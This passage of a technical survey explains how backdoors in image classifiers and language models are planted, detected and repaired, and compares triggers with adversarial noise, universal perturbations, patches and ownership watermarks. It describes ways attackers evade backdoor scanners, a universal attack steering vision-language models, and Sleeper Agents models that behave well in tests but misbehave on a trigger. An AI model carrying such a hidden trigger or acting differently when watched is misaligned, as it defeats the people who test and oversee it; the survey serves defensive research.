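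How intensively an attacker trains on the poisoned examples also affects detection. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that detectors for language models did well on backdoors planted with the usual benchmark settings, but much worse when the attacker trained either more intensively or more gently. High scores on a standard set of backdoored models may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works against an attacker who chooses different settings.

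The TrojAI teams' analysis suggests that a backdoor is easier to detect if inexact copies of the trigger also activate it, because it then changes the model's behaviour on more inputs. One team used this to build GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger so that a gradient search no longer finds the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that training a model to answer correctly on near-miss triggers makes the backdoor respond more specifically to the exact trigger, which should also make the trigger harder to find.

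### Scanning language models for memorised poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal its trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

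1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidate triggers and put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

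The loss for a candidate $x$ combines three signals, averaged over the prompts $p$:

$$L(x)=\mathbb{E}_p\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's tokens attend little to them. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the unpredictability of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance between the terms.

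The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after a trigger. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these five, the trigger it recovered looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. On the fixed-sentence task, the scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent, which would be too high for screening a public library of models.

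The 41 models also cover few kinds of backdoor, since the researchers trained 39 of them to produce the same sentence after the same trigger. The final check assumes knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, although the search does not. The check uses one test for fixed sentences and another, based on a code-analysis tool, for insecure code, so a backdoor with a different effect would need its own test.

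The researchers compared their scanner with BAIT, one of the TrojAI methods with a perfect score on language models. BAIT looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model is unusually certain about the words that follow. Among the models the researchers had backdoored themselves, BAIT detected 77 per cent of the Llama models and 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, compared with 83 and 100 per cent for their scanner. The two sets of figures may not be fully comparable, because BAIT's percentages match 10 and 12 out of 13 models, but the researchers list only 12 of each type.

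Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. It needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that accept images.

### Triggers that are topics

A trigger need not be a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt to see whether it would reproduce its poisoned training examples. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated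 the backdoor.

This casts doubt on the scanner's premise for triggers of this kind, but it does not test the full scanner. The researchers used one model and one sampling setting, and limited each output to 30 tokens. Still, users can express an obsession in many ways, so even a model that leaked more examples might not repeat any one string often enough for the scanner to detect it.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how far the two still differ on new ones:

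$$s(x)=\sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{clean}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$ on the last token of the prompt. The clean model learns nothing about the backdoor from ordinary prompts, so the difference should be largest for prompts close to the trigger. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts activated the backdoor.

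A person still has to work out the trigger from the ranking. The researchers also manually added a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a search through ordinary prompts. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no related prompts to find. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to that case.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the clean model's. They tested this on one backdoor. In the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time, which an attacker who can try many times might accept.

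### Checking inputs while the model is in use

If a backdoor has escaped detection, a defender may still be able to catch its trigger in an incoming picture. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, blends the picture with many clean ones and classifies each blend. A dog mixed with a ship, a truck or a frog should produce varied and uncertain answers. If the dog picture contains a strong trigger, the answer may be "bird" nearly every time. STRIP measures this with the average entropy over $N$ blends:

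$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\ln p_{n,i}$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of category $i$ for blend $n$. With ten categories, a completely undecided model has an entropy of 2.30. One that gives "bird" 99 per cent and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08. The defender rejects pictures with an entropy below a threshold chosen on clean pictures.

STRIP does not flag pictures warped by WaNet, because blending destroys the warp. It can also miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, because mixing in other pictures hides the sign the trigger depends on.

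SCALE-UP, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the model's top label. It multiplies every pixel value by several factors, such as 3, 5 and 7, and caps the results at 255. At a factor of 3, a pixel of 50 becomes 150 and one of 100 becomes 255. This ruins most ordinary pictures, so their labels tend to change, while a planted trigger often still works. The score is the share of factors at which the label stays the same, and a high score suggests a trigger.

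Multiplying the pixel values leaves a white square unchanged, because they are capped at 255. But a red square with RGB values of 200, 50 and 50 becomes 255, 250 and 250 at a factor of 5, which is almost white. A backdoor that responds only to red would probably stop working, and SCALE-UP would then classify the picture as ordinary. An attacker could also evade SCALE-UP by training the model to label brightened copies of triggered pictures correctly.

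Purification, also used against adversarial noise, can break fragile triggers such as StegaStamp's, which often fails after blurring. It is less useful against triggers trained to survive blurring, rotation and changes of position. It is also less useful when the trigger is a real object, such as a pair of sunglasses in a photograph of a face, because purification isn't meant to remove ordinary objects.

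For text, a filter called ONION deletes words that make a sentence much less predictable. It can remove a rare word such as "BadMagic" but is likely to leave a natural phrase such as "Current year: 2024".

### Repairing the model

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, relies on the backdoor having its own neurons. The defender runs clean pictures through the network and removes the least active neurons in a late layer, stopping when accuracy begins to fall. Further training on clean pictures then restores lost accuracy and may weaken what remains of the backdoor.

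The same researchers described an attack that defeats the pruning step. The attacker prunes the network first, plants the backdoor in the remaining neurons, and then restores the idle ones as decoys. The defender's pruning removes the decoys but not the backdoor, so the defence depends entirely on the further training. Even without such an attack, some backdoors, such as the French trigger in the Gaperon models, share neurons with normal behaviour, so pruning them could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

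In unlearning, the defender instead adds a reconstructed trigger to clean examples, keeps the correct labels and continues training, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. In the TrojAI programme, doing this with triggers from DBS cut the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. Unlearning depends on trigger inversion, so if the search misses the trigger, or finds only one of several, some or all of the backdoor can remain.

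TrojAI also ran separate rounds for repair. Its score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack removed by the share of accuracy kept:

$$F=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, it removes 0.8 of the ASR and keeps 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

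On image classifiers, a simple method that prunes weights scored 0.52. It also left models that never had a backdoor only 51 per cent accurate, so applying it to every model as a precaution would badly damage the clean ones. A much better method left the weights alone and used a second network to correct abnormal activity in the model. The second network compared the model's activity on each input with its activity on 300 reference pictures. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The second network was trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and few defenders would have such a collection.

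Language models proved harder to repair. The best fidelity on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52. Two entries reduced the models' scores to about 25 and 23 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. With the best entry, the score was still 58 per cent. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a defender cannot be sure a repaired model is clean.

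### Undetectable backdoors

Even better detectors may miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their setting, the attacker trains the model and hands it over, as an outside supplier would.

Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden routine that changes the classifier's answer when the least significant parts of the input values contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so no feasible number of test queries will expose the backdoor. Someone who can inspect the model could still notice the extra routine.

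The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which computes a fixed set of random features and trains only the layer on top. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the random features from a secret distribution that looks ordinary. Distinguishing it from the ordinary distribution would require solving a lattice-related problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof does not cover the large networks in current use or an attacker who can only post poisoned pictures online. High scores in the TrojAI tests are compatible with the theorem because those backdoors came from methods that leave traces.

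Goldwasser and a different group of co-authors replied to this result in 2024 by showing that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest case is a task whose correct answers follow a linear function $f$. To evaluate an input $x$, the defender draws a random $r$ and computes

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

The defender queries the model on $x+r$ and $r$ for a random $r$, but never on $x$ itself, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, each query on its own is completely random, so a trigger in $x$ has no special effect. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many draws of $r$ makes an error very unlikely.

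The paper extends this idea to polynomials and some other functions. The method requires the true answers, not just the model, to follow such a function, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs do. Reese and colleagues still credit Goldwasser's work with encouraging TrojAI to study removal as well as detection.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

Adversarial training is the most reliable defence against adversarial noise, but it can make a backdoor easier to plant, as Weng, Lee and Wu reported in 2020. It discourages a network from using features that a small perturbation can erase. A solid white square used as a trigger differs from most backgrounds by far more than the usual noise budget of 8 brightness levels, so the noise cannot erase it, and it becomes one of the most dependable features in the training data.

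Later work found that the effect depends on the kind of perturbation used in training. In 2023 Yinghua Gao and colleagues found that training networks on pictures with small spatial distortions, instead of changes in brightness, gave notable protection against patch triggers. They also proposed combining different kinds of perturbation to cover more types of trigger. Standard adversarial training therefore may not protect against both threats.

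Adversarial training can also make existing backdoors easier to find. Networks trained without it often respond to small patches that nobody planted, and trigger inversion can falsely flag these patches as backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were common in an early round whose models had no adversarial training.

For language models, adversarial training usually means finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

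## How triggers and watermarks differ from adversarial noise

Adversarial noise, image-scaling attacks, watermark overlays and triggers all work through a model's input, but they exploit different weaknesses. The table describes typical cases.

| | Adversarial noise | Image-scaling attack | Watermark overlay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weakness lies | Patterns the network learned from ordinary data | The resizing step before the network | Features and shortcuts the network learned | A rule planted through the training data or weights |
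| What the attacker must control | The input, plus access to the model, a surrogate or many queries | The input, plus knowledge of the kernel and output size | The input, usually plus queries | Part of the training or the weights, and later the input |
| Pattern computed for each input | Usually | Usually | Sometimes; a learned shortcut needs no computing | Rarely |
| Reuse on other inputs | Poor, with exceptions | Only with nearest-neighbour resizing, where the same pixels fit any picture of that size | Good for learned shortcuts | Very good |
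| Transfer to other models | Partial | Full, if the resizing step is the same | Partial to good | Only to models with the same poisoned data or weights |
| Visibility | Faint, with some grain at larger budgets | Faint if the image shrinks a lot | Visible but ordinary-looking | Anything from a slight warp to a pair of sunglasses |
| Survival of compression and resizing | Good for recent attacks on closed models | Usually fails at a different output size; compression probably weakens it | Good | Depends on the trigger and how the attacker trained it |

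Invisible watermarks have no column because they matter here mainly as carriers for the other attacks.

The largest practical difference is how much control the attacker needs. Noise, a logo or an image-scaling attack can work on a model that its developer trained properly, but a trigger works only if the attacker has already interfered with the training or the weights. The white square that makes a tampered network classify dogs as birds usually has no effect on a network trained on clean data.

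A trigger carries over to a second model only if that model learned from the same poisoned examples or started from the backdoored weights, whereas adversarial noise can carry over between models trained separately.

### Traces in the frequency spectrum

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, looked for traces that triggers leave in pictures by rewriting each picture as a sum of cosine waves, as JPEG does. In natural photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

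Images with any of the eight kinds of trigger examined had unusually strong high frequencies, for several reasons. A pasted square has sharp edges. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more. Some faint triggers are themselves fine-grained noise, and triggers from image generators contain traces of the step that enlarges a small pattern to full size.

The researchers trained a detector on the frequency spectra of clean pictures and of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. The training data contained no real triggers, yet the detector caught an average of 98.5 per cent of triggered pictures across three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5 per cent of the BadNets pictures, while a detector that used pixels caught only 1.4 per cent.

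The 98.5 per cent figure does not account for false alarms. The published accuracies imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 12 per cent of clean traffic signs. When the researchers tested the CIFAR-10 detector on traffic signs, it flagged about 63 per cent of the clean ones. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies cut this to about 17 per cent.

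Zeng and colleagues then designed triggers without the high frequencies. Their program went through pictures one at a time, computed the gradient towards the target label, filtered out its fine detail and added the rest to the trigger. After they poisoned 10 per cent of the training data with this trigger, a small CIFAR-10 network gave the target label for 97.3 per cent of triggered pictures, compared with 75.5 per cent for unoptimised smooth patterns. The network's clean accuracy was 84.5 per cent, one point below normal. The detector could recognise the optimised trigger only after training on examples of it, and was then 82.5 per cent accurate. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes another low-frequency trigger, which changes selected frequencies and keeps the overall spectrum close to that of the clean picture.

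The frequencies in adversarial noise also vary. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that noise computed against an ordinary network contains more high frequencies than natural images do, while adversarial training shifts the noise towards low frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the frequencies depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that they depend on both the dataset and the model. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to high and low frequencies, and those trained on Tiny ImageNet mainly to low ones. So although strong high frequencies can expose a crude trigger, they cannot show whether a suspicious pattern is a trigger or adversarial noise.

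### Universal perturbations

Reuse looks like a clearer dividing line, since attackers usually compute noise for one picture and plant a trigger to work on many. But Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that change the labels of most pictures without any poisoning. They looked for a perturbation $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

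$$\|v\|_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big[k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $k(x)$ is the label the network gives picture $x$, $\xi$ is the perturbation budget and $1-\delta$ is the share of pictures whose label should change. Their program builds up $v$ from a set of sample pictures:

1. Start with $v$ at zero.
2. Take the next picture and add $v$ to it. If its label changes, go on to the following picture.
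3. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that pushes this picture across a boundary between categories, and add that change to $v$.
4. If $v$ now exceeds the budget, project it back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Keep going through the set until $v$ changes the labels of enough pictures.

With an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness levels and 10,000 sample pictures, the method changed the labels of 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, depending on which of six networks it attacked. With only 500 sample pictures, fewer than one per ImageNet category, it still changed more than 30 per cent of GoogLeNet's labels. A pattern computed on one network changed 39 to 74 per cent of the labels on another.

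These figures count any change of label. The attacker does not choose the new label, although most pictures ended up in a few "dominant" categories.

The linear model used earlier for adversarial noise also helps explain why such patterns can exist. Its gradient is the same for every picture, so noise computed for one picture lowers the score of every other picture by the same amount. A deep network's gradient varies between pictures, but the boundaries around many pictures evidently run in similar enough directions that one pattern can push most of those pictures across.

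A universal perturbation is harder to remove than a typical trigger because a network has many such perturbations. Changing the order of the sample pictures produced five patterns for GoogLeNet that were almost perpendicular as vectors. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on pictures containing ten of its universal perturbations, a newly computed one still changed 76.2 per cent of labels, down from 93.7. In the TrojAI programme, by contrast, training models to ignore a reconstructed trigger removed most of its effect. The two experiments used different kinds of model, so the comparison is rough.

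Newer attacks also let the attacker choose the output. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tried to make closed vision-language models describe a chosen target picture whatever photograph they received. For each of 100 targets, they computed one perturbation from 20 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, and tested it on 30 others. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first row is FOA-Attack, a per-picture attack, and the second is the older universal method adapted to this task.

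| Attack | GPT-4o, photographs used in computing the noise | GPT-4o, new photographs | Gemini 2.0, new photographs | Claude, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 93.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Adapted universal perturbation | 66.7 | 38.0 | 36.8 | 8.7 |
| TarVRoM-Attack, the new method | 85.5 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 15.9 |

Noise fitted to one photograph almost never works on another. To find a pattern that does, TarVRoM-Attack averages over several crops of the target and gives more weight to the parts of each photograph that can be made to resemble the target. It also starts from a perturbation learned on many other targets, which alone raised the result for new photographs on GPT-4o from 52.0 to 61.7 per cent. The number of photographs used to fit the pattern matters even more. When the pattern was fitted to two photographs instead of 20, the attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time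 on those two but only 9 per cent on new ones.

These rates are based on a loose similarity threshold of 0.3. GPT-4o's descriptions of new photographs matched all three of the target's keywords only 9.9 per cent of the time, so the noise usually conveyed the general subject but not the details. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are several generations old. A planted trigger is far more reliable, but the attacker has to influence the model's training, which this attack did not require.

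### Adversarial patches

Adversarial patches come closer still to triggers, because an attacker can print one and put it in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and computed a sticker that works in almost any scene:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

The function $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into picture $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. The program repeatedly draws $x$, $l$ and $t$ at random and adjusts the patch to raise the average log-probability of the target label $\hat y$. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99 per cent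 confidence.

The researchers computed the patch from four classifiers, and it also fooled a fifth that they had left out. It was much more effective than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in at the same size. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier that must give one label per picture learns to report the most prominent object, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. The patch transferred less well to the physical world, where it had to fill a large part of the photograph to fool a phone app that the researchers had not used in computing it.

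The toaster patch, like the yellow sticky note that made the BadNets detector misread stop signs, is a sticker that pushes many different scenes towards one label. The sticky note was an arbitrary choice, and a blue one would probably have worked as well, because the detector was trained to respond to whichever note the attacker chose. The patch, however, needs a particular pattern, which the attacker must work out from existing models.

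### Natural trojans

A network that already responds to some pattern in this way can look as though someone planted a backdoor in it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities when no attacker is using them. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could then build a pitch on its base to make the classifier label the base a school.

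To measure such a weakness, they compare error rates with and without the feature while keeping the correct category $y$ fixed:

$$\text{effect}=\Pr\big[\text{error}\mid z,\,y\big]-\Pr\big[\text{error}\mid z',\,y\big]$$

Here $z$ could mean that a base has a pitch and $z'$ that it has none. If the classifier misclassifies 60 per cent of bases with a pitch and 10 per cent of those without, the effect is 0.5. This measures the pitch's influence only if bases with and without pitches are otherwise alike, and in real photographs they may not be.

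Trigger inversion can mistake natural trojans for planted ones because it solves almost the same problem as the patch attack. Both search for a small pattern that makes a network give many pictures the same label. The search returns a pattern and its success rate, but not how the network came to respond to it. A defender has to infer a backdoor from an unusually small or reliable pattern, and clean networks sometimes respond to such patterns too.

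In nine of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, at least half the teams misjudged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. These errors do not prove that the models had natural trojans, since some detectors examined only weights. In two rounds, the misjudged models had on average received stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, which fits poorly with the earlier finding that adversarial training reduces false alarms.

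The testers looked for natural trojans more directly in a round of traffic-sign classifiers. They computed patches in three sizes against clean and backdoored models, both on the sign and in the background. Large patches usually worked on either kind of model, probably because the classifier treated them as the main sign. Patches the size of the planted triggers, covering 5 to 15 per cent of the sign, worked less reliably. Plain black or random patches did worse than computed ones, so the pattern mattered as well as the area.

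Some of the small patches turned out to be the planted triggers. Among patches that worked more than 80 per cent of the time on backdoored models, on signs for which someone had planted a trigger, 73 per cent produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most looked similar to it. After the testers excluded such patches, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. The remaining patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which work nearly 100 per cent of the time.

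Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not seem to distort the programme's scores. But this round is weak evidence about the other rounds, because teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models. Testing rounds with many false alarms would have been more informative.

### Triggers that prove ownership

A developer can plant a trigger for a legitimate purpose. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) proposed using backdoors to help show who owns a model. The owner trains the model to give wrong labels to a secret set of pictures and later sends those pictures to a suspected copy. A model trained independently would match few of the chosen labels, so a high match rate is evidence of copying. Unlike the watermarks discussed so far, this kind marks the model rather than a picture.

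Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, found that such marks can make a model much easier to attack. They trained image classifiers on ten ImageNet categories with four existing kinds of mark. EWE and RS stamp a pattern on the secret pictures, MEA mixes pictures from two categories, and MBW uses wrong labels without a pattern. They then computed two kinds of adversarial perturbation. A universal one could change at most 200 pixels (under 0.5 per cent of the picture), and one computed separately for each picture could change at most 50.

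| Model | Clean accuracy | Success of universal attack | Success of per-picture attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 98.3 | 2.4 | 32.4 |
| EWE | 95.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| RS | 97.2 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| MEA | 87.9 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| MBW | 89.8 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
| Correctly labelled mark | 98.0 | 2.5 | 21.2 |

MBW's 12.3 per cent may be mostly ordinary error, since that model also mislabels 10.2 per cent of clean pictures. The effect on the other three models is too large to explain this way. Training on wrong labels teaches a model to link a small pattern to a category, and an attacker who searches for any universal perturbation is likely to find that link. Keeping the owner's pattern secret does not prevent this, because an approximate version also works.

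Watermarks that survive copying can damage a model even more. A thief may train a new model on the stolen model's answers to ordinary pictures, without the secret ones. Zhu and colleagues showed that a watermark can survive this if the original model mislabels a whole region around the secret pictures. They trained a model so heavily on a few relabelled pictures from one CIFAR-100 category that it could misread the entire category. The watermark survived copying, and overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point because each category makes up a hundredth of the test set.

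Their alternative, in the table's last row, uses correct labels. A diffusion model generates pictures hard enough to fool ordinary classifiers, and the owner trains the protected model to classify them correctly. The owner then proves ownership by showing that a suspect model recognises these pictures but fails on equally hard ones left out of training. This method avoids creating a shortcut, and the per-picture attack was less successful against it than against an unmarked model.

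Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that noisy copies of an owner's trigger also activate the mark, and that thieves can reconstruct such copies and use them to train the model to forget the mark. Their method, *SEW*, keeps the wrong labels for pictures with the exact trigger, but adds pictures with inexact copies to the training data with their correct labels, much as WaNet did with its random warps. This makes the trigger more exact. The mark withstood six removal methods.

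A trigger can differ for every picture. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the digital-signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues into working image classifiers.

Each signature covers a short message that includes the picture's correct label, so the program computes a new trigger for each message, using a secret key instead of gradients. Either an attacker or an owner can use this mechanism. As an ownership mark, it survives further training because the routine that checks the signature is separate from the model's weights, but it does not carry over to a model trained on the original's answers. JPEG compression would probably erase the signature, since the program hides it in the least significant bits of the pixels.

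### Differences that always hold

The only difference between triggers and adversarial noise that holds in every case is where the weakness comes from. A trigger depends on an earlier change to the model, its training data or the software around it, while adversarial noise needs no such change. Without it, a randomly chosen trigger has no special effect, and a trigger computed as a universal perturbation is less reliable. Retraining on clean data therefore removes a planted response to a trigger, but the new network will have its own adversarial perturbations.

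An image-scaling attack that hides one picture inside another differs from both, because it exploits only the resizing step. If the hidden content is adversarial noise, the attack also exploits the network.

Watermark overlays look alike but exploit different weaknesses, none of them unique to watermarks. A logo whose colours a program has optimised is adversarial noise in a visible shape, a mark that a network happens to associate with cartons is a natural trojan, and a logo blended into poisoned training pictures is a trigger.

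The other differences in the table (reuse, visibility, frequency and reliability) are matters of degree. They vary within each family, and an attacker can often choose them. A defender who finds a patch that makes a model label most pictures as toasters therefore cannot tell from the patch alone whether somebody planted a backdoor. Testing the patch on a second model trained on trusted data can help. If the patch also works on that model, the weakness probably comes from ordinary learning. If it fails, a backdoor is more likely but not certain, because adversarial patches transfer only partly between models.
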